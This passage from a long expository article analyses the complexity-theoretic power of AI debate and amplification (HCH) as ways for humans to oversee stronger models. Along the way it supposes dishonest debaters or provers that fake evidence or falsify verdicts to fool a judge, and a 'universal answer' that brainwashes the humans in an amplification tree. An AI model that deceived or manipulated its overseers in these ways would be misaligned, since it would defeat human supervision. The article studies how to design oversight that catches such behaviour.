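The machine also has to be deterministic. Irving and colleagues point out that if every step includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, she might claim that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. Whatever Bob disputes, the debate ends at a single toss, which could well have come up heads. The theorem still holds if the question specifies the random choices in advance, because the simulation is then deterministic. But Irving and colleagues doubt that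 practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes early in the simulation have large effects later. In 2018 they left finding a natural protocol for random simulations as an open problem.

### Why debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

Theorem 1 states that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. If the debate has polynomial length and H runs in polynomial time, debate also can't solve any problem outside PSPACE, though the theorem doesn't state this.

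The proof applies the back-up-and-retry search from the switch game to any debate, with H deciding who has won at the end of each possible debate. Alice has a winning position on her turn when at least one of her possible statements leads to a win for her, and on Bob's turn only when all of his possible statements do. For a debate with 100 statements of 1,000 bits each, the program may have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different debates, but it only has to store 100,000 bits at a time, plus whatever memory H needs.

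The limit comes from the judge's running time and the length of the debate, not from the debaters. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so they might be able to solve problems in EXP or even harder ones. But if a problem lies outside PSPACE, no polynomial-time judge H exists for which optimal debates of polynomial length always give the right answer.

According to Fortnow, J. M. Robson showed in 1984 that finding the winner in checkers on an N × N board is EXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in EXP. The problem is this hard because the rules allow exponentially many moves. If a rule stopped the game after polynomially many moves, the problem would be PSPACE-complete, and two debaters could settle it by playing.

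Irving and colleagues suggest how debaters could handle a game that is too long for the debate. If the debate is limited to 100 moves, Alice may say that the game can't be resolved in that time. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold on. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. Either way, the debate settles whether Bob can force a win within 100 moves, which is an easier question than whether he can force one at all. If Alice holds on, H learns that the harder question is still open, which is much better than getting a wrong answer.

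### The same theorem in 1976

Complexity theorists had known both directions of this result for four decades. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker calls the judge a verifier and the contest a debate system. The system is correct if the first debater can force a "yes" verdict exactly when "yes" is true. Drucker states that a problem has a polynomial-time debate system if and only if it is in PSPACE, and credits the theorem to Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer's 1976 work and their 1981 paper with Dexter Kozen. He also credits Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall with essentially showing that debates with a fixed number of rounds, k, correspond to the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy.

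The original papers were about a type of computer. NIST, the US standards institute, lists two from the same 1976 conference in its online dictionary, one by Chandra and Stockmeyer and one by Kozen on parallelism. The three combined their results in *Alternation* (1981). An ordinary nondeterministic machine can branch into several next steps, and it accepts if at least one branch accepts. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer added a second kind of branching, in which the machine accepts only if all the branches accept. They proved that a machine with both kinds can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory.

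Such machines can be described as games between two players. Alice chooses the branch where one success is enough, and Bob chooses where all must succeed. Chandra and colleagues already mentioned winning strategies in games as an application. They also proved that the machines can solve every problem in EXP if their memory, rather than their time, is limited to a polynomial amount. In the corresponding games, players can move pieces on a board for exponentially many turns, as in N × N checkers, without a record of earlier moves.

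Even the comparison between kinds of supervision had a precedent. Sudan imagined voters who can only do polynomial-time computations and asked how complicated a claim election candidates could prove to them. If the candidates don't campaign, the answer is P. If they publish a position paper of limited length, it is NP, and if they hold a full debate, it is PSPACE. These are the first, second and last rows of the table that Irving and colleagues published fifteen years later.

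Later work reduced how much of a debate the judge has to read. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved that every PSPACE problem has a debate in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, chosen using random numbers. The judge always accepts when the answer is yes and the first debater plays well, and has at least some fixed chance of rejecting when the answer is no and the opponent plays well. Drucker showed how to make such debates not much longer than the computation an ordinary judge would have to do.

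Irving and colleagues added the column of training methods in 2018. In the older work, the debaters are a device for classifying problems, so it doesn't matter that nobody could build them. Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters, replacing the verifier with a person, and using the game's outcome as the reward.

### What the analogy is for

The mathematics does not apply directly to trained systems and human judges, which is why Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments analogies. No system they could train would count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by counting those in every half, quarter and smaller part of the range, and human judges make mistakes, while the proof assumes the judge is an error-free algorithm.

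"AI safety via debate" argues that if the only feedback comes from a person who judges answers directly, that person's ability to check answers limits what the system can learn to do well, however capable the system becomes. Under the theorem's assumptions, debate raises this limit from NP to PSPACE without making the judge any smarter. Practical systems are likely to run out of ability long before they reach the higher limit, so supervision would not be the bottleneck.

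For example, an amateur can judge a Go game between two far stronger players by checking that every move is legal and counting the score at the end. The amateur could not have found the moves and may not understand why they were good, but the players can still improve. The score is a useful signal even when the players are imperfect, although it doesn't prove which side would have won with perfect play.

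## Is NP really the limit with only one AI system?

Theorem 1 shows that optimal debate reaches PSPACE. The abstract of the 2018 debate paper contrasts this with direct judging, which "answers only NP questions". Whether this limit holds depends on what the judge may do, and complexity theorists have known since 1990 that a judge with slightly more freedom can answer much harder questions with a single AI system.

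### What direct judging covers

NP is the correct class under the restrictions in the version that Irving and colleagues analyse. The judge, H, checks a single message and can't ask a follow-up question. H is also deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on the same message.

Relaxing only one of these restrictions changes little. If the judge may ask follow-up questions but is still deterministic, the model can work out every question in advance and put all its answers into one message, so the class is still NP. If the judge may toss coins but still receives only one message, the class is MA, which most complexity theorists believe equals NP.

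The NP baseline is also one-sided, because it guarantees short evidence only for yes answers. Some questions have short evidence for either answer. For example, 7 is evidence that 91 has a factor between 2 and 9, and the factorisation 7 × 13 shows that 91 has no factor between 2 and 6, because the judge can check that both numbers are prime. But if a large switch puzzle has no solution, a model trained by direct judging can only fail to produce one, which leaves the judge with nothing to check. Debate handles both answers equally well, because swapping the debaters' roles turns a debate about a question into a debate about its opposite.

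*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a widely read post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, misreports this baseline. It says that Irving and colleagues "actually note" that debate reaches only NP if one does not assume optimal play and considers only problems that a polynomial-time human can judge. The debate paper contains no such statement. A commenter who could not find it suggested that Hubinger had meant ordinary checking by a polynomial-time judge, without debate, and Hubinger agreed.

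The difference matters because Theorem 1 doesn't identify a class of questions that debate can still settle when the debaters play imperfectly. If Bob misses Alice's mistake, the judge may reach a wrong verdict even on an easy question. But a claim close to Hubinger's is true. Suppose a deterministic judge accepts a "yes" only when the transcript proves it, however badly the debaters played. The transcript is then a witness, and the questions the judge can settle this way are those in NP.

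### Random questions instead of a second debater

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. A single prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time judge, who may ask questions over many rounds and choose them at random. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, define IP as the class of problems for which some prover convinces the judge with certainty when the answer is yes, and every prover fails at least two thirds of the time when the answer is no. Twenty independent repetitions reduce a false prover's chance of convincing the judge every time to less than one in three billion.

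Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP equals PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. One untrusted system can therefore prove to a polynomial-time judge everything that two debaters can.

The three-switch puzzle from the start shows the main idea. At least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, and exactly one of switches 2 and 3. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the expression

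(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₂ + x₃ − 2x₂x₃)

equals 1 if a setting obeys both rules and 0 if it breaks one. Its sum over all eight settings is the number of solutions, which is three. Suppose Alice claims that there are four. The judge asks her for the sum as a function of x₁, with the other two switches already added up. The true function is x₁ + 1, which gives 1 when switch 1 is off and 2 when it is on. Alice needs two values that add up to four, so she might send 2x₁ + 1.

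The judge then picks a random number from a million possibilities, say 5, and substitutes it for x₁. Alice's function gives 11, while the true one gives 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so whichever false line Alice sends, the judge has at most a one in a million chance of picking the crossing point. Alice now has to defend the false claim that the remaining sum is 11 when x₁ is 5. She and the judge do the same for x₂ and x₃. (Some of these functions are curves, but simple curves also cross only a few times.) Once every switch has a random number as its value, the judge works out the expression at those numbers and finds that it does not match Alice's last claim.

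The judge must choose the number after Alice has committed to a function, and Alice must not be able to predict it. If she knew in advance that the judge would pick 5, she could send (8x₁ + 14)/9. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 6, which is correct, so she would have nothing false left to defend. The proof therefore needs both interaction and randomness.

In the debate about counting primes, random choices would almost always have missed the error, so Bob had to lead the judge to it. Turning the puzzle into algebra spreads the error out, because a false function disagrees with the true one almost everywhere. Random numbers can then replace Bob's choices. Drucker describes Shamir's proof as a debate in which the second player's statements are completely random.

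The example only counts solutions. To cover all of PSPACE, Shamir also had to translate the alternating moves of the switch game into arithmetic. "For all" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there exists" becomes their sum minus their product. The resulting polynomials would soon become too complicated for the judge to read, so the proof includes steps that simplify them along the way.

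A strong objection to the 2018 comparison is that the jump from NP to PSPACE does not require a second AI system, since random follow-up questions are enough. An interactive proof also gives the judge a better guarantee than a debate, because a false claim almost always fails whatever the prover does, while in a debate it fails only if the opponent plays well enough to expose it.

### Why the proof fails for a human judge

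The judge's last step was to evaluate the rules with switch 1 set to 5, which is easy with a formula. But suppose the final check is whether a particular person would approve of a plan, and each switch is a choice in the plan, such as whether to include a safety valve. The person can consider the plan with or without the valve, but setting that switch to 5 doesn't describe a plan, and nobody has a formula for the person's approval that the judge could evaluate at 5.

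Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply in their 2023 paper on debate that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, which means it can fail when all the parties may query the same oracle. An oracle is a black box that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. A program can query it but can't inspect how it works. The paper models human judgement as an oracle. This fits training, where developers can ask a person for a verdict on a model's output but can't write that person out as a circuit.

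To see why, imagine a control system with 100 switches and a person who can look at any setting of them and judge whether it is dangerous. Alice claims that no setting is dangerous. Suppose she is right and some interactive proof lets her convince the judge. Now change the person's verdict on one setting, chosen at random from the 2¹⁰⁰. Even if the judge asks the person a million questions, the chance that one of them is about that setting is less than one in 10²⁴. If none is, Alice can give the same answers as before and convince the judge of a claim that is now false.

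A debate deals with this easily. Bob names the dangerous setting, and the judge asks the person about it.

Theorists knew about this obstacle before Shamir's proof. According to Russell and Sundaram, Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle for which interactive proofs can't handle all such "there is no exception" claims. Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed that the same holds with probability 1 for a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses. Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed in 1981 that natural complexity classes relate in the same way with or without a random oracle. Their hypothesis implied that IP is smaller than PSPACE. Shamir's theorem was a serious counterexample, and it made theorists more careful about drawing conclusions from oracles.

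The reply on behalf of debate avoids this mistake. It uses an oracle to model the human judge, whose verdicts are available only by asking, not to guess what is true of ordinary programs.

### What the oracle version of debate needs

Russell and Sundaram state that debates of polynomial length still match PSPACE exactly for every oracle, provided the judge may read the whole debate. The halving protocol for long computations shows why. Alice and Bob narrow their dispute to one step, as before. If that step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks it and compares the answer with Alice's.

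PSPACE here means the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory when it may also query the oracle. If a program could work out an answer in polynomial memory by consulting a person, even exponentially many times, then two optimal debaters can establish that answer in front of a polynomial-time judge who consults the same person. The class changes with the oracle, so the problems about human values that debate can solve depend on who is consulted.

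The proof also depends on counting the space where a program writes its oracle questions as part of its memory, as Russell and Sundaram do. Without this rule, a program with little memory could write out an exponentially long question one symbol at a time, and no polynomial-time judge could repeat it. The rule is reasonable for human oracles, since nobody can read a question of that length.

The debaters need access to the oracle too. Bob can't name the dangerous setting unless he knows what the person would think of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret the judge's queries as real questions to human raters and the debaters' queries as predictions, based on what the models have learned about human judgement. This is demanding because it assumes the predictions are correct. The simplest version also requires the person to answer the same question the same way every time.

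*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes an AI system's work as a computation in which humans can judge each step. On that view, a question may involve much ordinary calculation as well as human judgement. Shamir's theorem still applies to any part that is pure calculation. For instance, one system can prove the result of a long simulation to a judge if its rules are written out in full. But a single prover may be unable to prove a result that depends on very many human verdicts.

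### How much of a debate must the judge read?

Similar algebra underlies the debates of Condon and her colleagues, in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits. That seems too few to judge reliably, because the judge never reads most of what the debaters say, and a single false bit could decide the outcome.

In Drucker's version of the construction, the debaters first encode their debate in an error-resistant code. When the true answer is no, Bob can make sure the transcript differs in a fixed fraction of its bits from every transcript that would justify a "yes". Alice then adds a proof, in a special format, that the judge would have accepted the transcript. A few random checks of the transcript and the proof have a fixed chance of exposing her, because her error is no longer confined to one place. For a question of n bits, the judge needs only about log n random bits to decide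 where to look.

Russell and Sundaram showed that this saving fails relative to a random oracle. If the judge may read only a fixed power of n debate bits, such as n³, then with probability 1 there are questions in NP that the debate can't settle, even though the judge may run for any polynomial time. Their proof uses witnesses longer than this limit. To query the oracle about a witness, the judge has to submit all of it, and a judge who has read only n³ bits can't submit a string of n⁶ bits that only the debaters know.

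The table compares the arrangements. In the last column, each class includes access to the oracle.

| Arrangement | Judge is an ordinary program | Judge can also query a random oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One message, no random choices | NP | NP |
| One prover, many rounds of random questions | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE |
| Two debaters, judge reads everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two debaters, judge reads a constant number of debate bits | PSPACE | Not even all of NP |

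Human attention is expensive, so the amount of reading matters in practice as well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count every bit that the judge reads, including bits of the question, which Condon and her colleagues had left out of their count. They show that about log n bits are enough for any problem in PSPACE, up to a constant factor. (Their result also covers PSPACE/poly, which allows a program a short hint that depends only on the length of the question.)

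In their protocol, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. If the calculation has a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

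The judge can't do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. With three reads, each chosen based on the previous ones, a judge can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different positions. Reaching a million positions takes at least 20 reads, and random choices can save no more than about three. The 2026 paper concludes that a million-bit question requires only around 20 reads, however complex the problem is. That is somewhat optimistic, because the number of reads depends on the length of the judge's calculation. If the calculation takes n² steps, the protocol uses 43 reads, which is still a tiny part of the debate.

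The result treats the judge as an ordinary circuit and leaves open how much work it takes to consult a human oracle. If the disputed step is a question to a person, the person has to read the question. A dispute over a 1,000-bit passage would require the person to read about 1,000 bits, however few bits Bob used to point to it.

### When one AI system can be enough

A random oracle is the worst case for a single prover, because its answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other. Human judgement has far more structure. Someone who finds one setting of a control system dangerous will probably object to similar settings too. IP = PSPACE fails with random oracles, which rules out a method that works for every black box, but there may be methods that work for black boxes with more structure.

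The case for requiring relativisation is therefore a rule of thumb. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They accept this aim but ask whether one prover can achieve it, citing a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient interactive proof can relativise for all computations. If a result depends on thousands of answers from a random oracle, and changing any one of them changes the result, the judge has to check them all.

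Chen and colleagues then look for computations without this weakness. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, suppose a model claims that most of a million reviews are favourable, and that changing 1% of the verdicts would not affect the majority. If the model has falsified more than 1% of the verdicts, a judge who checks 500 at random has less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. If it has falsified fewer, the conclusion is still right.

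Spot checks are not enough when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover can correctly answer questions that don't follow from those answers. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover first commits to its records by sending short checksums of the questions and answers. It then proves, level by level, that each question the judge inspects follows from the earlier answers. One version needs a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is, but it protects only against polynomial-time provers.

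They also consider oracles that are themselves low-degree polynomials. This removes the obstacle to Shamir's algebra, because the judge can now ask for the oracle's value when a switch is set to 5, and a single query is enough. Any database of yes/no entries can be extended to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a new point generally depends on all the entries, so someone the judge trusts has to compute it. No one knows how to extend a person's judgement in this way.

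Both results are about computations that the prover can carry out in polynomial time and that the judge wants to check with less computation. They show that a second debater is unnecessary for some of these computations, but they don't restore IP = PSPACE for human judges.

How often this helps depends on how many important questions are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that robustness is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every verdict being right is not worth much. They propose asking several people and taking the majority. But their opening example is a legal contract, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who used the same example earlier, note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. One bad clause may be enough to make a 1,000-clause contract unacceptable. If eleven people judge each clause, changing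 six of the 11,000 verdicts can still reverse the conclusion. The contract is then robust only for ε below 6/11,000, so the number of spot checks is on the order of 1,800, more than the number of clauses.

In a debate, Bob only has to point to the bad clause. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, at least one with an incentive to tell the truth.

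## Which complexity class does amplification reach?

Amplification trains a single model, with no opponent to expose its mistakes. The human asks copies of the model for help, and each copy has learned to answer as a human with further copies would. These copies form a tree, and the difficulty of the questions it can answer depends on its depth and on how much information the copies can exchange.

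Christiano and colleagues do not name a complexity class in their amplification paper of October 2018. They come closest when they say that a trained model approximates an exponentially large team. If each person may ask ten subquestions, a tree with two levels has 11 people, one with three levels has 111, and one with ten levels has about 1.1 billion. The team grows exponentially with the number of levels. But a complexity class describes how the resources needed grow with the length of the question, and the paper does not specify how many levels a question of a given length may use.

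The paper instead assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone. Its main example compares two designs for a public transit system. Some copies estimate how useful each design would be, others estimate its cost or look for risks, and the human weighs the results. The cost estimate is split further into construction, maintenance and disruption. Christiano and colleagues point out that this teamwork does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. These points make the assumption plausible, but they don't establish which questions a team could answer.

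A reader commenting on *Humans consulting HCH* asked what the hardest problem was that a ten-level tree could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree would do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers, but he added that most people were less optimistic.

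### Games and recursion

The complexity-theoretic reading of amplification comes from the debate paper, published five months before the amplification paper. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. They match debate to the definition of PSPACE in terms of adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to the definition in terms of recursion of polynomial depth. A recursive procedure solves a problem by calling itself on other problems, and its depth is the largest number of calls that are unfinished at once.

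The three-switch game shows how the definitions are related. Alice sets switch 1, Bob sets switch 2 and Alice sets switch 3. She wins if at least one of switches 1 and 2 is on and exactly one of switches 2 and 3 is on. Amplification determines whether Alice can win without anyone playing the game. The first human asks whether she can win with switch 1 off and whether she can win with it on, and answers yes if either reply is yes. The humans at the next level split their questions by the position of switch 2 and answer yes only if both replies are yes, because Bob sets that switch. The humans below them split their questions by the position of switch 3 and need only one yes. At the bottom, eight humans each check one complete setting against the rules.

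| Switches 1 and 2 | Rules obeyed with switch 3 off? | With switch 3 on? | Can Alice win from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | no | no | no |
| off, on | yes | no | yes |
| on, off | no | yes | yes |
| on, on | yes | no | yes |

Bob can win by leaving switch 2 off if switch 1 is off. If switch 1 is on, Alice wins whatever Bob does, so the first human answers yes.

The tree has eight leaves, but a program that explores it one branch at a time has to store at most three switch positions, plus the answers it has yet to combine. This is why recursion of polynomial depth stays within PSPACE even when the tree is exponentially large.

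A toy problem adapted from Christiano and colleagues' experiments shows that such recursion also covers all of PSPACE. A permutation rearranges 64 items, and the model has to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. The human asks where the item is after half of them, then asks where an item starting there would be after the same number again. If the total is odd, the human applies the permutation once more. Four rounds of halving reduce the problem from 63 repetitions to 31, 15, 7 and then 3, and the human can work out three repetitions by looking them up directly.

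The same halving works when the rearrangement is replaced by one step of a computer program. It finds the program's state after 2ᵐ steps with about m levels of recursion. As in the debate about a long computation, any halting program with m bits of memory finishes within about 2ᵐ steps, so polynomial depth is enough to solve any problem in PSPACE. In debate, Bob picks one half to dispute, but a human in amplification needs both halves, and the second subquestion depends on the answer to the first.

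The argument assumes that every answer is exactly right. In the experiments, a hand-written program took the human's place, and a second model learned to imitate that program. At each level, the imitator and the main model together were slightly less accurate than the main model alone was one level below, because they needed several correct answers to produce one.

### Shallow trees

Debate and amplification both reach PSPACE at polynomial depth, but debate needs fewer levels for some questions. Suppose a human wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. In a debate, Alice names the best one, and Bob names a better one if he can, so two statements are enough. In amplification, the human asks for the best destination in each half of the list and compares the two winners. Each half is split in the same way, so this takes ten levels.

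Irving and colleagues conclude that shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification because the depth of the amplification tree must grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations. Someone who could compare ten destinations at once would still need four levels. If the options are itineraries of 100 yes/no choices, the tree needs 100 levels, while the debate still takes two statements.

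A debate with a fixed number of statements can settle the questions at the corresponding level of the polynomial hierarchy, while amplification with a fixed number of levels can settle only questions in P. A polynomial-time human can ask only polynomially many subquestions, so a three-level tree, for example, contains polynomially many humans, and one program could do all their work in polynomial time. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy equals P and debate loses this advantage over amplification.

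Irving and colleagues attribute debate's advantage to who chooses the subquestions. They divide amplification into three trained modules: an Answerer, a Questioner that produces subquestions, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge. But the Questioner learns by imitating a human, so it can only ask questions that a human would think of. In a debate, Bob can search every destination for one that beats Alaska, including those a human would not think of.

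They suggest training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner would then do Bob's job, and amplification would no longer need the extra depth. Developers could also bring debate closer to amplification by training the debaters on statements people have written.

Debate and ordinary amplification make similar but not identical assumptions about people. Debate assumes that, with a human judge, lying is harder than arguing against a lie. Ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, when a human must both come up with the questions and judge the answers.

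### What it means to access a class

Hubinger made the comparison more precise in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumes a human, H, who can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. The model, M, can be arbitrarily powerful, and H can consult it during training. A training method accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy for which every optimal model answers every instance correctly. An optimal model has the lowest possible loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

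As in the debate theorem, H may use a different strategy for each problem. M's answers only have to be right whenever M is optimal, and H doesn't have to be able to check them, so H's confidence in them depends on knowing that training has fully succeeded. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, which show that a method can access a class but leave open whether it can access a larger one.

For amplification, Hubinger trains M to predict what H would answer with M's help. If M gives H's actual answer a probability of r, its loss on that question is −log r. The loss is zero on every question only if

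M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

Here H(q, M) is H's answer to q after consulting M. The training questions must include every question that H might pass to M, because otherwise M could have zero loss and still give wrong answers to subquestions.

The complexity class depends on the form of the messages, which is still open. In weak HCH, messages are plain text, and H has only polynomial time to read and write them.

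### Passing the tape along

In Hubinger's first proof, H simulates a Turing machine. The machine's head marks the place on the tape where it is working. For example, a simple machine that adds 1 to a binary number starts with its head at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. It turns 011 (three) into 100 (four) in three steps.

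| Steps taken | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, head |
| 1 | 0 | 1, head | 0 |
| 2 | 0, head | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, head (stopped) | 0 | 0 |

In Hubinger's strategy, each human performs one step of a Turing machine's computation. The first human sends a copy the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the machine's current state. The copy works out what these will be after the next step and sends them to another copy. When the machine accepts or rejects, the copies pass the result back up the chain unchanged.

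H can write each message in polynomial time only if the tape has polynomial length. Machines that meet this condition solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The chain has one human per step, so it can be exponentially long. Halving the number of steps at each level, as in the permutation problem, would shorten it to polynomially many levels.

### One cell at one time

On 22 July 2020 Hubinger strengthened the result for weak HCH to EXP. A machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape. H cannot send that tape in a message, but can ask about a single cell at a single time step.

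For example, the human might be asked "What is in cell 2 after two steps?" The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 1, 2 and 3 after one step. The human asks three copies about these cells and learns that they contained 0, 1 and 0, with the head on cell 2. Under the machine's rules, the head then replaced the 1 with a 0 and moved left. So after two steps, cell 2 contains 0 and the head is no longer there.

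The copy that received the question about cell 2 after one step likewise asks about the three cells at the start, when they contained 0, 1 and 1, with the head on cell 3. The machine read the 1 in cell 3 and moved its head left, so cell 2 kept its 1 and the head moved there. The human can answer questions about time zero without further help by reading the starting digits from the original question.

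The first human finds the machine's final answer by calculating a time by which it must have halted and asking what state it is in at that time. If the machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a time or a cell's position takes about 100 bits to write down, so every question is short even though the full tape might not fit on all the computers in the world.

Hubinger uses the same method but numbers the cells from the head instead of from the end of the tape. His written strategy contains two minor errors. It starts the machine on a blank tape, so the machine never receives the question, and it returns the old symbol for a cell that the machine has just overwritten. Both are easy to fix because H knows the question and the machine's rules, and the result still holds.

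EXP is known to be larger than P, so an optimal model trained by amplification provably can answer questions the human cannot. The corresponding claim for debates of polynomial length is only a conjecture, because P and PSPACE might be equal.

### Why PSPACE and EXP are both right

Irving and colleagues associate amplification with PSPACE, while Hubinger's revised proof reaches EXP. Hubinger doesn't discuss the difference, so this explanation is inferred from the definitions. Irving and colleagues' 2018 reading allows polynomially many levels of recursion. The cell questions in Hubinger's proof go back through the computation one step at a time, so they need as many levels as the machine takes steps, which can be exponentially many. Weak HCH allows this because it limits each person's time and the length of each message, but not the number of levels.

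Upper limits provide a way to check this explanation. With polynomial depth, a program can explore the tree while storing only its current path, so amplification cannot go beyond PSPACE. With exponential depth, the path may be too long to store in polynomial memory. If messages have at most m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the original question, there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. If no question leads back to itself, a program can fill in a table of all their answers, starting with the questions that need no help. This takes exponential time, so weak HCH cannot go beyond EXP under these conditions.

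The table is much smaller than the tree because the tree repeats the same questions many times. For a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the tree could have up to 3 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, but it contains only about 2²⁰¹ different questions.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's alternating machines follow the same pattern. They solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when their time is limited to a polynomial, and exactly those in EXP when only their memory is. Their time corresponds to the depth of an amplification tree, and their memory to the length of its messages.

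Deeper recursion also takes longer to train, because the model first learns to answer the questions that need fewer levels of help. If each round of training adds one level, a 100-level recursion takes 100 rounds, while the cell questions for a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps take 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. A model might generalise and skip levels, but Hubinger's proof covers only models that are already optimal, not how training produces them.

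Limiting the total number of calls restricts amplification more than limiting depth does. If the whole tree shares a budget of calls, as Ought suggests, and that budget is polynomial in the length of the question, then the humans together do only polynomial work, and amplification can solve only problems in P.

### Pointers and R

Strong HCH allows pointers, so H can go back to passing the tape along instead of asking about individual cells. Each message contains the machine's state, the symbol at the head, and a pointer to the tape on each side. Each pointer leads to the nearest cell on that side and a pointer to the cell after it. If the machine moves left, H opens the left pointer to find the next symbol and attaches the symbol just written to the front of the tape on the right.

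H touches only a few cells, however long the tape is, and spends most of the time copying the original question into the next message. The proof therefore works for every machine that always halts, with no limit on time or memory, so strong HCH accesses R. Ought used the same arrangement of pointers to argue that such schemes can carry out any computation.

R is known to be larger than EXP. Strong HCH cannot go beyond R if every chain of subquestions ends. Each human asks only finitely many questions, so the tree is then finite, and a program with unlimited time could work through all of it.

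The results below for the different forms of amplification all assume an optimal model, a polynomial-time human and chains of questions that end.

| Levels of recursion | Messages | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Short text | P |
| Polynomially many | Short text | PSPACE |
| No limit (weak HCH) | Short text | EXP |
| No limit (strong HCH) | Text with pointers | R |

The human is equally capable in every row. The rows differ in how many levels the tree has and how much information one person can pass to another. In strong HCH, for example, a person can pass on an entire library without having read it.

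### Questions that lead back to themselves

The equation M(q) = H(q, M) has M on both sides. A model that satisfies it for every question is called a fixed point, and there may be more than one. Suppose H asks M the same question and repeats its answer. A model that always answers yes then predicts H perfectly, and so does one that always answers no. If H instead gives the opposite of M's answer, no fixed point exists.

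Machines that never halt cause the same problem. If a machine alternates forever between two configurations, the human who receives either one asks about the other. Answering "accept" for both is consistent, but so is answering "reject" for both, and training doesn't favor either. Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be right, so a strategy that relied on such a question would fail.

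His proofs avoid this because their chains of questions always end. When H passes the tape along, each message brings the machine one step closer to halting. In the cell questions, the time counts down to zero. The answers at the end of a chain do not depend on M, and each level's answers determine those one level up, so only one set of answers is consistent.

A real person's questions may not be so orderly. A commenter on *Humans consulting HCH* imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If everyone in the tree consults the model before replying, everyone might receive this answer and repeat it, and the model's predictions would all be correct. Christiano replied that HCH isn't uniquely defined unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of them ends. He added that if there is a bad solution, someone has to do the work of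 ruling it out.

Another commenter suggested that people could pass along a record of how many times a question has been divided, or the whole list of questions that led to it. They could then notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. In a simple version, each question carries a number, each subquestion carries a smaller one, and anyone who receives a zero must answer without help. The universal answer can then spread only if someone comes up with it without consulting anyone.

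A countdown also sets the maximum depth of the tree. If it starts at 100, there are at most 100 levels below the first human. But a message can just as easily include a number with 100 binary digits, which allows about 10³⁰ levels. With plain-text messages, amplification reaches PSPACE if the starting number grows polynomially with the length of the question, and EXP if its number of digits grows polynomially.

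## What does the theorem assume about the judge?

Irving and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they model judges as "limited but free of error". The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that the judge, H, is chosen to fit the problem, always gives the same verdict on the same debate, and decides only by the rules of the protocol. Human judges differ from H in all three ways, and some of these differences matter more than others.

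### A judge made for the problem

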